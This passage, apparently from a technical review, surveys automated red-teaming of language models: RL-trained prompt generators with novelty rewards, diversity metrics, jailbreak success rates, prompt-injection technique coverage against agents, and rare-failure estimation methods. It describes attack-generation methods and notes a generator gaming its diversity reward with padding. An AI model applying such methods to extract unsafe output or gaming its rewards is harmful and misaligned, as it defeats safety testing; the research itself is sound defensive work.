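Instead of using a grid, a developer can train the generator with reinforcement learning and reward it for tests unlike its earlier ones. If the developer rewards only failures, the reward doesn't encourage the generator to search further once it has found a few prompts that cause them.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore added a bonus for novelty. Leaving out terms that keep the text natural and the generator's choices varied, the reward is

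success − λ₁ · (word overlap with earlier tests) − λ₂ · (embedding similarity to earlier tests),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each kind of novelty. Suppose one prompt scores 0.9 for success and has a similarity of 0.8 to earlier tests, and another scores 0.7 and has a similarity of 0.1. Success alone favours the familiar prompt. If the reward subtracts half the similarity, the familiar prompt earns 0.5 and the newer one 0.65.

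In a task where GPT-2 continued film reviews, this generator drew about as many toxic responses as one trained on success alone, but its tests were much more varied. In tasks with instructions, it also drew more toxic responses. Hong and colleagues tried an existing method that rewards variety in the tested model's responses, but it did not make the tests much more varied, because familiar tests can produce varied responses. Making the generator's choices more random helped only slightly.

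According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), a novelty bonus for tests that differ in meaning from earlier ones encourages diversity at first but loses its effect as training continues. The likely reason is that the bonus depends on average similarity to all earlier tests, so after 100,000 tests, an exact copy of one barely changes the average.

A generator may also learn to raise its diversity score without producing anything new. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make tests look more different, so they penalised length.

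### Choosing goals before writing tests

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, split test generation into two steps. First, a language model lists many goals, such as making an assistant include a particular phrase, with a criterion for judging each one. It can invent the goals from a few examples or extract them from an existing dataset. The goals are varied, but simply asking the tested system to meet them rarely works, so the second step uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to write tests that achieve them.

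The reward multiplies scores for success, similarity to an example for the assigned goal, novelty compared with the generator's earlier attempts, and brevity. Multiplying prevents the generator from neglecting any of them. A test with 1.0 for success and 0.2 for novelty has the same sum as one with 0.6 for both, but its product is 0.2 instead of 0.36. To reward new styles in particular, the team removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compares what remains.

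The table shows results from testing whether GPT-4 Turbo would break safety rules. Both kinds of diversity are average distances between embeddings, and the figures for the trained generators are averages of three training runs.

| Generator | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward (method of Hong and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
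| Goals first | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals first, plus a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The untrained generator scored highest on diversity but found almost no failures. Choosing goals first gave both more diversity and more success than the novelty reward, although results for the novelty reward varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues also read some of the tests and thought those from the novelty reward looked fairly uniform, even though their diversity score seemed high.

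The failures were less varied than the list of goals. In this experiment, half of the success reward came from the assigned goal and half from a general detector of unsafe text, and the generators learned mainly to satisfy the detector. With the reward for earlier attempts, tests achieved their assigned goals only about 3% of the time. The method worked better on instructions hidden in web pages and tool results, where the assigned goal was the only measure of success. The generators achieved 32% to 42% of their goals in that setting, with nearly the same overall diversity as the untrained generator. A developer who uses this method should therefore count how many of the listed goals the tests achieve, as well as how many goals are listed.

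### How trained generators narrow

Perez and colleagues' generator, which came to rely on questions about being invisible, was an early case of a generator's output becoming less varied as the generator improved. Tava measured this process in three training runs, in each of which a generator was trained against a model that was also learning to resist. After every update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours, and Tava compared the average distance between prompts for the same behaviour with the distance before training.

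By the end, the generators had kept 61% to 63% of their original spread. Their first-attempt success rate against a fixed copy of the tested model had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Part of the apparent narrowing came from longer prompts. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the generators had kept 68% to 72% of their original spread.

In two of the runs, the spread increased before it fell, reaching 141% of its starting value after one update and 166% after two. Someone who measured the spread only at those points would have concluded that training made the tests more varied.

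Two runs also had almost identical average distances but different outcomes. In one, a single pattern accounted for 79% of the successful prompts at the end. In the other, successes were spread over four patterns with shares of 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Entropy over the patterns did distinguish the two runs. A program assigned the pattern labels by matching each prompt to the nearest of seven short descriptions, without human checks. Tava also ended training early after seeing intermediate results, and did not run a comparison that could isolate the cause of the narrowing.

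Adding a diversity reward does not reliably improve a test generator. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a generator to pursue any goal described in ordinary language. On goals like those in training, its success rate rose from 34% to 85%, but its successful tests became slightly less diverse. Adding a reward for diversity improved both success and diversity in some runs, but in others training collapsed and produced very poor generators. The team measured diversity by mean pairwise similarity, using the same small embedding model that Su and colleagues used when they found this measure weak, so small differences in diversity may mean little.

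Different metrics can also give conflicting results on whether a generator's output has narrowed. Deng and colleagues had a generator rewrite prompts in the role of particular people. One role raised the success rate from 11% to 28% but lowered word diversity from 0.61 to 0.51. A second diversity measure uses embeddings to score how varied the changes are that turn a failed prompt into a successful one. It rose slightly for the same prompts, from 0.92 to 0.96. With new ordinary users invented for each prompt, the success rate and both diversity measures rose.

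### Trading success, diversity and realism

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, a study from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, measured these trade-offs directly. They took 14 safety policies, each describing a kind of harmful content, and had a generator write 20,000 prompts for each. They then scored the results in three ways:

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of prompts succeed.
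- Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the policies.
- Fidelity measures how closely the wording resembles that of real users. A small language model trained on real chatbot prompts measures how unpredictable each text is (its perplexity), and fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of generated ones.

If real prompts have a perplexity of 30 and generated ones 60, fidelity is 0.5. The table shows results for several versions of the generator against Llama 3.1 8B.

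| Generator | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, with instructions to avoid earlier topics | 8 of 14 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, with a push towards users' wording | 8 of 14 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes without near-duplicates | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
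| Trained on successes and users' wording | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained on successes without near-duplicates and users' wording | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate but reduced fidelity and the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training examples almost doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by about four percentage points. The final version outperformed the untrained generator on every measure, so improving one measure does not always mean worsening another. Its success rate was about eight percentage points lower than with training on successes alone, but it covered 76% more topics and its wording was more natural.

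Coverage here depends on the tested model as well as the generator, since a safer model leaves fewer policies "covered". Fidelity reflects how ordinary a request sounds, not how often users send it, so a request that nobody ever sends can still score well.

Hu and colleagues also count a prompt as successful only if all five of the tested model's answers to it are unsafe. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 50% of the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, and one that produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time passes about once in ten billion attempts. The filter selects prompts that reliably produce unsafe answers, which makes these prompts useful for retraining a model. It also removes almost every prompt that produces unsafe answers only occasionally, including everyday prompts that could cause many failures among millions of users.

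## Whether more diverse tests find more severe failures

A diversity or coverage score is useful for judging safety only if test suites with higher scores expose more of the severe failures. Researchers have been checking this since about 2019, first in image classifiers, where running thousands of suites takes little compute, and later in language models. Their results differ partly because some counted every wrong output, while others grouped wrong outputs into types.

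### Doubts about neuron coverage

Neuron coverage was an obvious score to try because it resembles the code coverage that programmers already used. In early results, test suites with high coverage seemed to expose more errors, but many of those suites contained images deliberately altered to fool the network. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for such images probably explains the errors better than coverage does. Images that fool a network exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search designed to cause errors will find them whether or not coverage helps.

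Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by deliberately raising neuron coverage. They took two standard methods that alter an image slightly until a network misreads it, and added a term that spreads activity more evenly among the neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images in total. Six of the eight networks classified digits or small photographs, and two estimated the steering angle from a car's camera.

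Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the success rate of the altered images, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results and with predictions that favoured a few classes in 21. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. They tested only altered images, so their results don't show what happens with ordinary ones.

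*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, also describes discouraging evidence on ordinary images. One team found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the share of natural images that a network got wrong. Another team compared test suites of equal size and found that neuron coverage rose with a suite's variety, measured by the number of classes it contained, but not with the number of errors. Surprise coverage, which measures how much a network's internal activity differs from its activity in training, rose with the number of errors but was largely unrelated to the number of classes.

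Other results in the survey are mixed. A 2025 study found that some coverage scores correlated with errors, but the correlations changed with the size of the test suite and the set of images. Two teams found that a network's uncertainty was better than coverage for choosing which inputs to test, while a third found that a version of surprise coverage did better than uncertainty.

Tests that raise coverage also do not reliably help repair a network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that improving coverage does not make a network more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that when researchers retrained networks on coverage-guided tests, the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

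### A diversity score that tracked distinct faults

The best evidence in favour of diversity comes from *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021). The researchers measured how varied the images in a test suite were without looking inside the network under test. A separate, widely used network converted each image into a vector. Their score, geometric diversity, is the squared volume that these vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 score 1 if they are at right angles, 0.19 if their cosine similarity is 0.9, and 0 if they are identical.

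The researchers also counted distinct faults instead of misread images, because a hundred images can fail for the same reason. A program grouped each network's mistakes into clusters of similar images with similar errors, and the researchers treated each cluster as one fault. To check whether each cluster had its own cause, they retrained two networks on 85% of a cluster and tested them on the rest. The retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore correspond roughly to separate causes, though repairing one fault partly repaired others.

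The researchers then drew 60 random suites of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of faults a suite exposed. The table gives the range of correlations across the five sizes for four combinations of network and images.

| Images and network | Geometric diversity | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 12-layer network | 0.25 to 0.32 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
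| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| Clothing, LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

Geometric diversity is consistently better, but its link to the number of faults exposed is modest. If diversity and fault counts both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that the more diverse of two random suites would expose more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

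The correlation might not be specific to faults, because a varied suite might reach more clusters of any kind, including clusters of images that the network processes correctly. To test this, the researchers clustered the whole test set for two of the networks and checked whether suites that reached more of those clusters also exposed more faults. They found no significant positive correlation, which makes this explanation less likely.

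A more serious limitation for rare failures is that the researchers left out mistakes that resembled no others, because the program could not put them in a cluster. These made up between 3% and 9% of the misread test images. An isolated mistake may be noise, but a rare failure would also appear as an isolated mistake in a test set of this size. The correlations therefore apply to faults common enough to produce several similar mistakes.

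Selecting tests only for diversity also produces many inputs that the network handles easily. *DeepGD* (2023), a later method that uses the same score, therefore selects for both uncertainty and diversity. It favours images the network is uncertain about, because these are more likely to cause mistakes, and suites with high geometric diversity, so that the mistakes have different causes.

### Different coverage criteria, similar results

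The choice among coverage criteria may matter less than years of competing proposals suggest. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) used seven criteria to guide a generator that added effects such as fog, blur or brightness changes to images that a network had classified correctly. They combined each criterion with three ways of choosing seeds on four image sets, and ran each of the 84 setups for 15,000 rounds.

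Images generated using any one criterion usually scored within about 5% of the best result on the other criteria. Computing time varied much more. The fastest criterion, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from the centre of its class, took about two hours on average, while a detailed version of neuron coverage took more than two days. Vekariya and colleagues also retrained the networks on each criterion's misread images. Average accuracy on misread images from the other criteria rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with only small differences between criteria.

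Every setup used some coverage criterion, so the experiment does not show how an unguided generator would have done. The method of choosing seeds affected where the failures came from more than the criterion did. Only 7% of the available seeds led to a misread image with one older method, compared with 65% with another and 78% with a new method that limits how often the generator can reuse a seed.

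Using more seeds does not necessarily reveal more types of failure. Vekariya and colleagues produced about 1.5 million misread images, but all of them came from a fixed list of effects, and they did not group the images by cause. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which existing generators produced many redundant errors through a few kinds of change.

### Language models and the number of distinct successes

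With language models, researchers have mostly asked whether a search finds failures in different ways. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that word overlap and distance between embeddings are poor measures of this, because two prompts with distant embeddings can still use the same strategy to cause the same type of harm. They therefore sorted prompts into a 154-cell grid of 14 types of risk and 11 styles of request, and rewarded generators for producing prompts that belonged in their assigned cells.

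They compared this with training on success alone and with an existing method that keeps a varied collection of prompts by comparing their wording and embeddings. The table shows the share of cells each method filled against three models.

| What the training encouraged | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Success, with varied wording and embeddings | 74% | 75% | 80% |
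| Success in assigned cells | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The results partly support the argument. A method that relied on embeddings left a fifth to a quarter of the cells empty, but it still filled more than training on success alone did. Embedding distance was therefore a weak guide to strategy and risk, though still of some use.

The comparison also favours the grid method, because Wang and colleagues measured success on the grid they used for training. They had a different model relabel the styles afterwards, and their method kept its lead in a score that adds up the judge's ratings over all the cells. This makes it unlikely that the lead came from one judge's biases, but it does not show that the grid matches the ways the models fail.

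A cell counts as filled however low its best prompt scores, so a filled cell is not necessarily a failure. The score measures the judge's confidence that a response is unsafe, not how harmful the response is. The paper once describes the score as severity, but elsewhere describes it as confidence, which fits how the judge works. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the average score in a filled cell was about 0.7 with all three methods, so the grid method's advantage came from filling more cells, not from finding worse responses.

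As in *ASPIRE*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested in *AUTOPI* whether agents obey hidden instructions. They used a published list of 34 techniques for writing such instructions, and counted a technique as covered only if it succeeded at least once. Their score is the number of techniques covered. A broad search tried every technique on the list, and a focused search kept reworking one example that was already fairly effective. The table compares both searches with two existing methods on a benchmark of about 950 scenarios, using an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B.

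| Search | Scenarios with a success, at equal cost | Techniques with a success | Average number of techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search through the list | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| Focused search | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| Generator with a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Generator trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

The generator with the highest success rate succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the broad search but used ten fewer techniques. More successes give a method more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis repeatedly drew 98 successes at random for each method and averaged the number of techniques across draws (last column). The broad search still led, but its margin over the strategy library shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

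They recognised that their own measure might be circular, since the broad search uses the same list that defines the score. They took two precautions:

- Three runs of another model labelled each successful test from its text alone, without knowing which method had written it. A label counted if at least two runs agreed.
- They removed the goal from each text and measured diversity with embeddings, which do not depend on the list. With one embedding model, the broad search and the strategy library had the same Vendi score, 9.7. With another, the strategy library had the higher score.

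In scenarios where the focused search's starting example did not already work, the broad search led with both embedding models. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but smaller than the count of 31 against 22 suggests.

The result also depends on the benchmark. On a second benchmark with only 41 scenarios, a sample of eight successes contained an average of 8.8 techniques for the broad search and 16.9 for the strategy library. The library's tests combined about five techniques each, so a few successes covered many techniques. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model, the broad search succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios and the two existing methods in 5 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

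Damianakis and Psounis also cite results from ASPIRE itself. A search that only followed up promising tests succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. ASPIRE defines a vulnerability by its consequence as well as its method and setting, so this count comes closest to the number of failure types, which is what a developer wants to know.

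Less variety can still be better when a tester knows where to look, as in the example with 100 cells. Damianakis and Psounis describe a Google test in which an adaptive search succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios, while a search restricted to a single technique succeeded in 64%.

### No study measured rare severe failures

None of these experiments shows whether a more diverse suite finds more rare severe failures, because none of them counted such failures.

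| Study | What counted as a failure | How the researchers grouped failures | Severity graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | An altered image that a network misread | Not grouped | No |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | A misread image | Clusters of similar mistakes | No |
| Vekariya and colleagues | A misread image with an added effect | Not grouped | No |
| Wang and colleagues | A response that a judge rated unsafe | Type of risk and style of request | No |
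| Damianakis and Psounis | A hidden instruction that an agent carried out | Technique | No |

The closest thing to a severity grade in Guo and colleagues' survey is the reward measured in a study of programs that learn by collecting rewards. In that study, tests with higher coverage were associated with lower rewards, and a low reward can mean a worse outcome. But an average reward, like an average severity score, can hide one disaster among many good results.

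The number of failure types found does not show whether a test suite finds severe failures, because common types dominate the count. Suppose a system has 100 minor failure types, each appearing in 1% of tests, and one severe type that appears in one test in 100,000. A suite of 1,000 tests will almost certainly find all 100 minor types but has only a 1% chance of finding the severe one. Doubling that chance through greater diversity would be the most important improvement, but it would raise the expected number of types found only from 100.01 to 100.02. No experiment of the kind in the table would detect that difference.

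### Estimating what remains unseen

Developers can also score the failures that a suite has found instead of the inputs it contains. Böhme's work on software testing as species discovery provides a way to do this, using the Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good:

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

If 2,000 tests have produced 12 failure types that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test finds a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The next thousand tests should then find at most about six new types, since new ones become harder to find as testing continues.

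The reasoning needs no assumption about how many types exist. Let qᵢ be the share of the generator's tests that show type i, and suppose that each test shows at most one type. The next test reveals type i for the first time if the type was absent from all n earlier tests and appears now, so the chance of any new type is

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ.

A type appears exactly once in n tests if it shows up in one of them and is absent from the other n − 1. The expected number of such types is

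Σ n · qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Dividing this by n gives almost the same sum as before. Each term differs only by a factor of 1 − qᵢ, which is close to 1 for any uncommon type.

The estimate can change which suite looks better. Suppose suite A has 2,000 tests and finds 300 failures of 40 types, two of which appear only once. Suite B also has 2,000 tests and finds 100 failures of 60 types, 25 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next test finds a new type of failure is 0.1% for A and 1.25% for B, so a developer with money for more tests should spend it on B.

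However, a low estimate describes only the generator's inputs, so it is not evidence that a system is safe. Perez and colleagues' trained generator kept asking about being invisible, so it would soon have stopped finding new types of failure while most of the system remained untested.

The estimate also doesn't account for severity. A developer can apply the formula to severe types alone, but if the suite has found none, the formula gives zero. The rule of three is better in that case because it gives an upper bound above zero.

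False alarms can inflate the estimate. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of good results will produce about ten false failures in 2,000 tests. If each looks different, they could account for ten of the twelve types seen once. Splitting one failure type into several narrower ones has a similar effect.

The calculation also assumes that the generator behaves the same way throughout. Generators that learn from earlier results, such as those with an archive or a reward for novelty, break this assumption. A developer can freeze such a generator after training and apply the formula to a new batch of independent tests.

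### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test this directly by planting severe failures in a system and comparing how many of them different test suites find. For example, they could add a hidden rule to the billing assistant that makes the assistant reveal an account balance to an executor if the account has a second living holder. They would know exactly when the failure occurs and would not need a judge to recognise it.

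Some planted failures should occur only in an unusual situation, but every time it arises. Others should occur in everyday situations but only once in a thousand runs, because varied inputs will probably help much less in finding these. Adding equally rare but harmless failures would show whether diversity helps find severe failures in particular or rare ones in general.

The researcher would then generate suites with low, medium and high diversity, using the same number of tests and the same generator, which must have no information about the planted failures. Suppose there are 40 planted failures, and a low-diversity suite of 1,000 tests has a 10% chance of finding each one, while a high-diversity suite has a 15% chance. On average, the low-diversity suite would find four failures and the high-diversity suite would find six. Each count would typically vary by about two by chance, so one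 suite of each kind would not be enough to tell whether diversity made a difference. Around 17 suites of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

That is about 34,000 tests, roughly a third of the number of queries Jones and colleagues generated from a single instruction. For failures a hundred times rarer, the same design would need about 3.4 million tests.

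A few studies come close to comparing test suites of different diversity by the number of rare, severe failures they find, but none does so. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe one that used mutation testing, in which researchers make small changes to a network and count how many of the faulty versions a suite detects. This count was more sensitive to errors than neuron coverage was. Another study in the survey evaluated coverage criteria on networks trained on tampered data, which is a way to plant a failure. Bloom's developers planted quirks in language models to check the tool's scores, but the quirks were frequent.

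Even a clear result would apply only to failures that someone had thought to plant. These may be unusually easy for a generator to produce, because the situations people imagine are also common in its training text. A separate team could reduce this problem by choosing the planted failures from unpublished real incidents.

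## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

Counting failures is a slow way to measure a small probability. To estimate a failure rate of one in a million to within about 10%, a developer needs around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs. Several methods need far fewer runs, but they estimate different quantities, and their results are easy to confuse.

The failure rate in use is the sum of u(x) · f(x) over all inputs, where u(x) is an input's share of use and f(x) is its failure probability. Importance sampling can estimate f(x) for a single input, even when it is tiny. Subset simulation can estimate what share of a defined set of inputs leads to a failure. Extreme-value forecasting predicts the highest f(x) among many inputs. Replaying real conversations estimates the failure rate in use, but it works worst for the rarest failures.

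*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how probable it is. To estimate that probability from a search, a developer also needs to know how much more often the search produces the failure than ordinary sampling would.

### Weighting samples from a failure-prone model

Importance sampling draws samples from a source in which failures are common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. Take one fixed input. Let m(y) be the probability that the tested model responds with output y, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability of the input is

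f = Σ m(y) · h(y).

Now suppose that a second model gives output y with probability r(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by r(y) changes nothing, so

f = Σ r(y) · [m(y) / r(y)] · h(y).

This is the average of [m(y)/r(y)] · h(y) over outputs from the second model. A tester can therefore draw k outputs from that model, give each one the weight w(y) = m(y)/r(y), add up the weights of the failures and divide by k:

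estimated f = (1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) · h(yᵢ).

The weights are easy to calculate for language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output.

Suppose the billing assistant answers a certain question by revealing another customer's address once in 10,000 runs, and a failure-prone version does so in 20% of runs. If all the answers that reveal an address have the same weight, that weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs, the failure-prone version will fail about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, the correct value. The estimate will typically be within about 9% of the truth. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million runs for the same precision, and 500 runs of the original assistant would have a 95% chance of showing no failure.

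The second model must be able to produce every failure that the tested model can. If r(y) is zero for some failure, the samples never include it, and weighting cannot correct for its absence. A very low r(y) is almost as bad. Suppose half of the assistant's failures reveal an address and half reveal a card number, so each kind has a probability of 0.00005. The failure-prone version reveals an address in 20% of runs but a card number in only 0.01%. With 500 runs, there is a 95% chance that no card number appears, and the estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true value. If one does appear, its weight is 0.5, and the estimate jumps to about ten times the true value. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the method is right on average. When the estimate is too low, the samples contain nothing to show that a kind of failure is missing.

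An ideal second model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the tested model produces them. Every weight would then equal f, the tested model's failure probability, and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing f. A second model that fails more often is not always closer to this ideal, because its extra failures may be ones that the tested model would hardly ever produce.

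### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of runs

Angell and colleagues first measured how much ordinary testing misses. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models, more than 15 million in all. A judge counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares these results with those from a single answer per request, for which the model always chose its most likely next token.

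| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of runs can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 runs per request.

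The team then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling, drawing the samples from a more failure-prone version of each model. The results matched those from direct sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which the team tested with 20 leading questions each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

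The saving is much smaller than in the billing example because real failures differ in their weights. It could be larger for rarer failures, but the comparison cannot show this. Even 10,000 direct runs give only a rough estimate of a small probability, since ten harmful answers are consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The team also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. The agreement therefore supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates, such as the 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for Phi-4 in the team's paraphrase experiment, depend on the method's logic and have not been checked directly.

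Importance sampling does not correct the judge's errors. When false alarms outnumber real failures, it accurately estimates the probability that the judge reports a failure rather than the probability that one occurs.

Angell and colleagues needed access to each model's internals, and they tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length first. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of successive replies. Ten replies with a weight of 2 each would have a combined weight of 1,024, so a few conversations could easily dominate the estimate.

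*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples only from the tested model, without a failure-prone version. The method regularly shifts its runs towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the failure, and weights the runs to keep the total probability correct. For example, if the beginning of an answer carries 1% of the probability and the method continues it in ten copies, each copy carries 0.1%. On safety-related tasks, the method was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. It can help only if the beginning of an answer gives some indication of how the answer will end.

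### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. The engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001. It requires a severity score that rises on the way to the failure. Let E₁ be the event that the score passes a modest threshold, E₂ that it passes a higher one, and so on up to the failure F. Because each event includes all the more severe ones,

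P(F) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ given E₁) · P(E₃ given E₂) · … · P(F given the last E).

A small version with 100 samples per level works as follows:

1. Draw 100 inputs at random from a defined distribution, run the system on them and score the results.
2. Keep the ten inputs with the worst results. The mildest of these ten sets the first threshold, which about one input in ten passes.
3. Make small random changes to the ten inputs until there are again 100 samples, all past the threshold. If a change takes the result back below the threshold, reject it and count the previous input again.
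4. Keep the worst ten of the new 100, raise the threshold and repeat.
5. Stop when failures have become common, and count them.

Step 3 also rejects some changes that would make an input less likely under the starting distribution. This keeps the relative frequencies of inputs past each threshold the same as in that distribution, so the fractions can be multiplied.

Suppose the tester keeps the worst tenth of 100 samples at each of four levels, and 30 of the final 100 samples are failures. The estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. The first set of samples takes 100 runs, and each of the next four takes 90 because it reuses the 10 samples kept from the previous set, for a total of 460. Direct sampling would need about 33,000 runs, on average, to produce one failure.

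With 100 samples per level, the standard error would be about 60% of the estimate even if the samples were independent. Direct sampling would need about 87,000 runs to match that precision. Using 1,000 samples per level would reduce the error to about 20%. In practice both errors are larger, because many samples are slightly altered copies of one another. If the first ten inputs happen to lead towards only one kind of failure, the later levels may never find the others.

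### Runaway answers in twelve models

Subset simulation needs inputs that can change in small steps, but prompts consist of whole words. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) address this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* with RareTrap, a system from September 2026. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. A small change in the numbers makes a small change in the prompt. The tested model receives only the prompt, so RareTrap also works on models available only through a paid service.

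The main test measured runaway answers, which are at least 20,000 tokens long. These waste computing power and are far from the worst thing a model can do, but length is easy to measure and rises gradually. RareTrap starts with 200 direct runs and stops if at least 20 produce runaway answers. Otherwise, it completes a first level of 1,000 runs and adds 900 for each further level.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning, needed four levels. The longest tenth of its first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens, and the next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the samples reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The table shows the results for ten open models and two commercial ones, all tested with prompts from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B.

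| Model | Estimated share of prompts with runaway answers | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 200 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 1,900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
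| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

These figures are meant for comparing models under the same conditions. Eshra and colleagues say the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. RareTrap's formula does not account for grammar or meaning, so its prompts are mostly strings of tokens that hardly any user would send.

Those conditions have a large effect. The team also scored repetition. With prompts from the Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary, 5.0% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were almost entirely repetitive, compared with an estimated 0.09% with a vocabulary from another small model. Sonnet's result also depends on its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so that estimate describes the model and the filter together.

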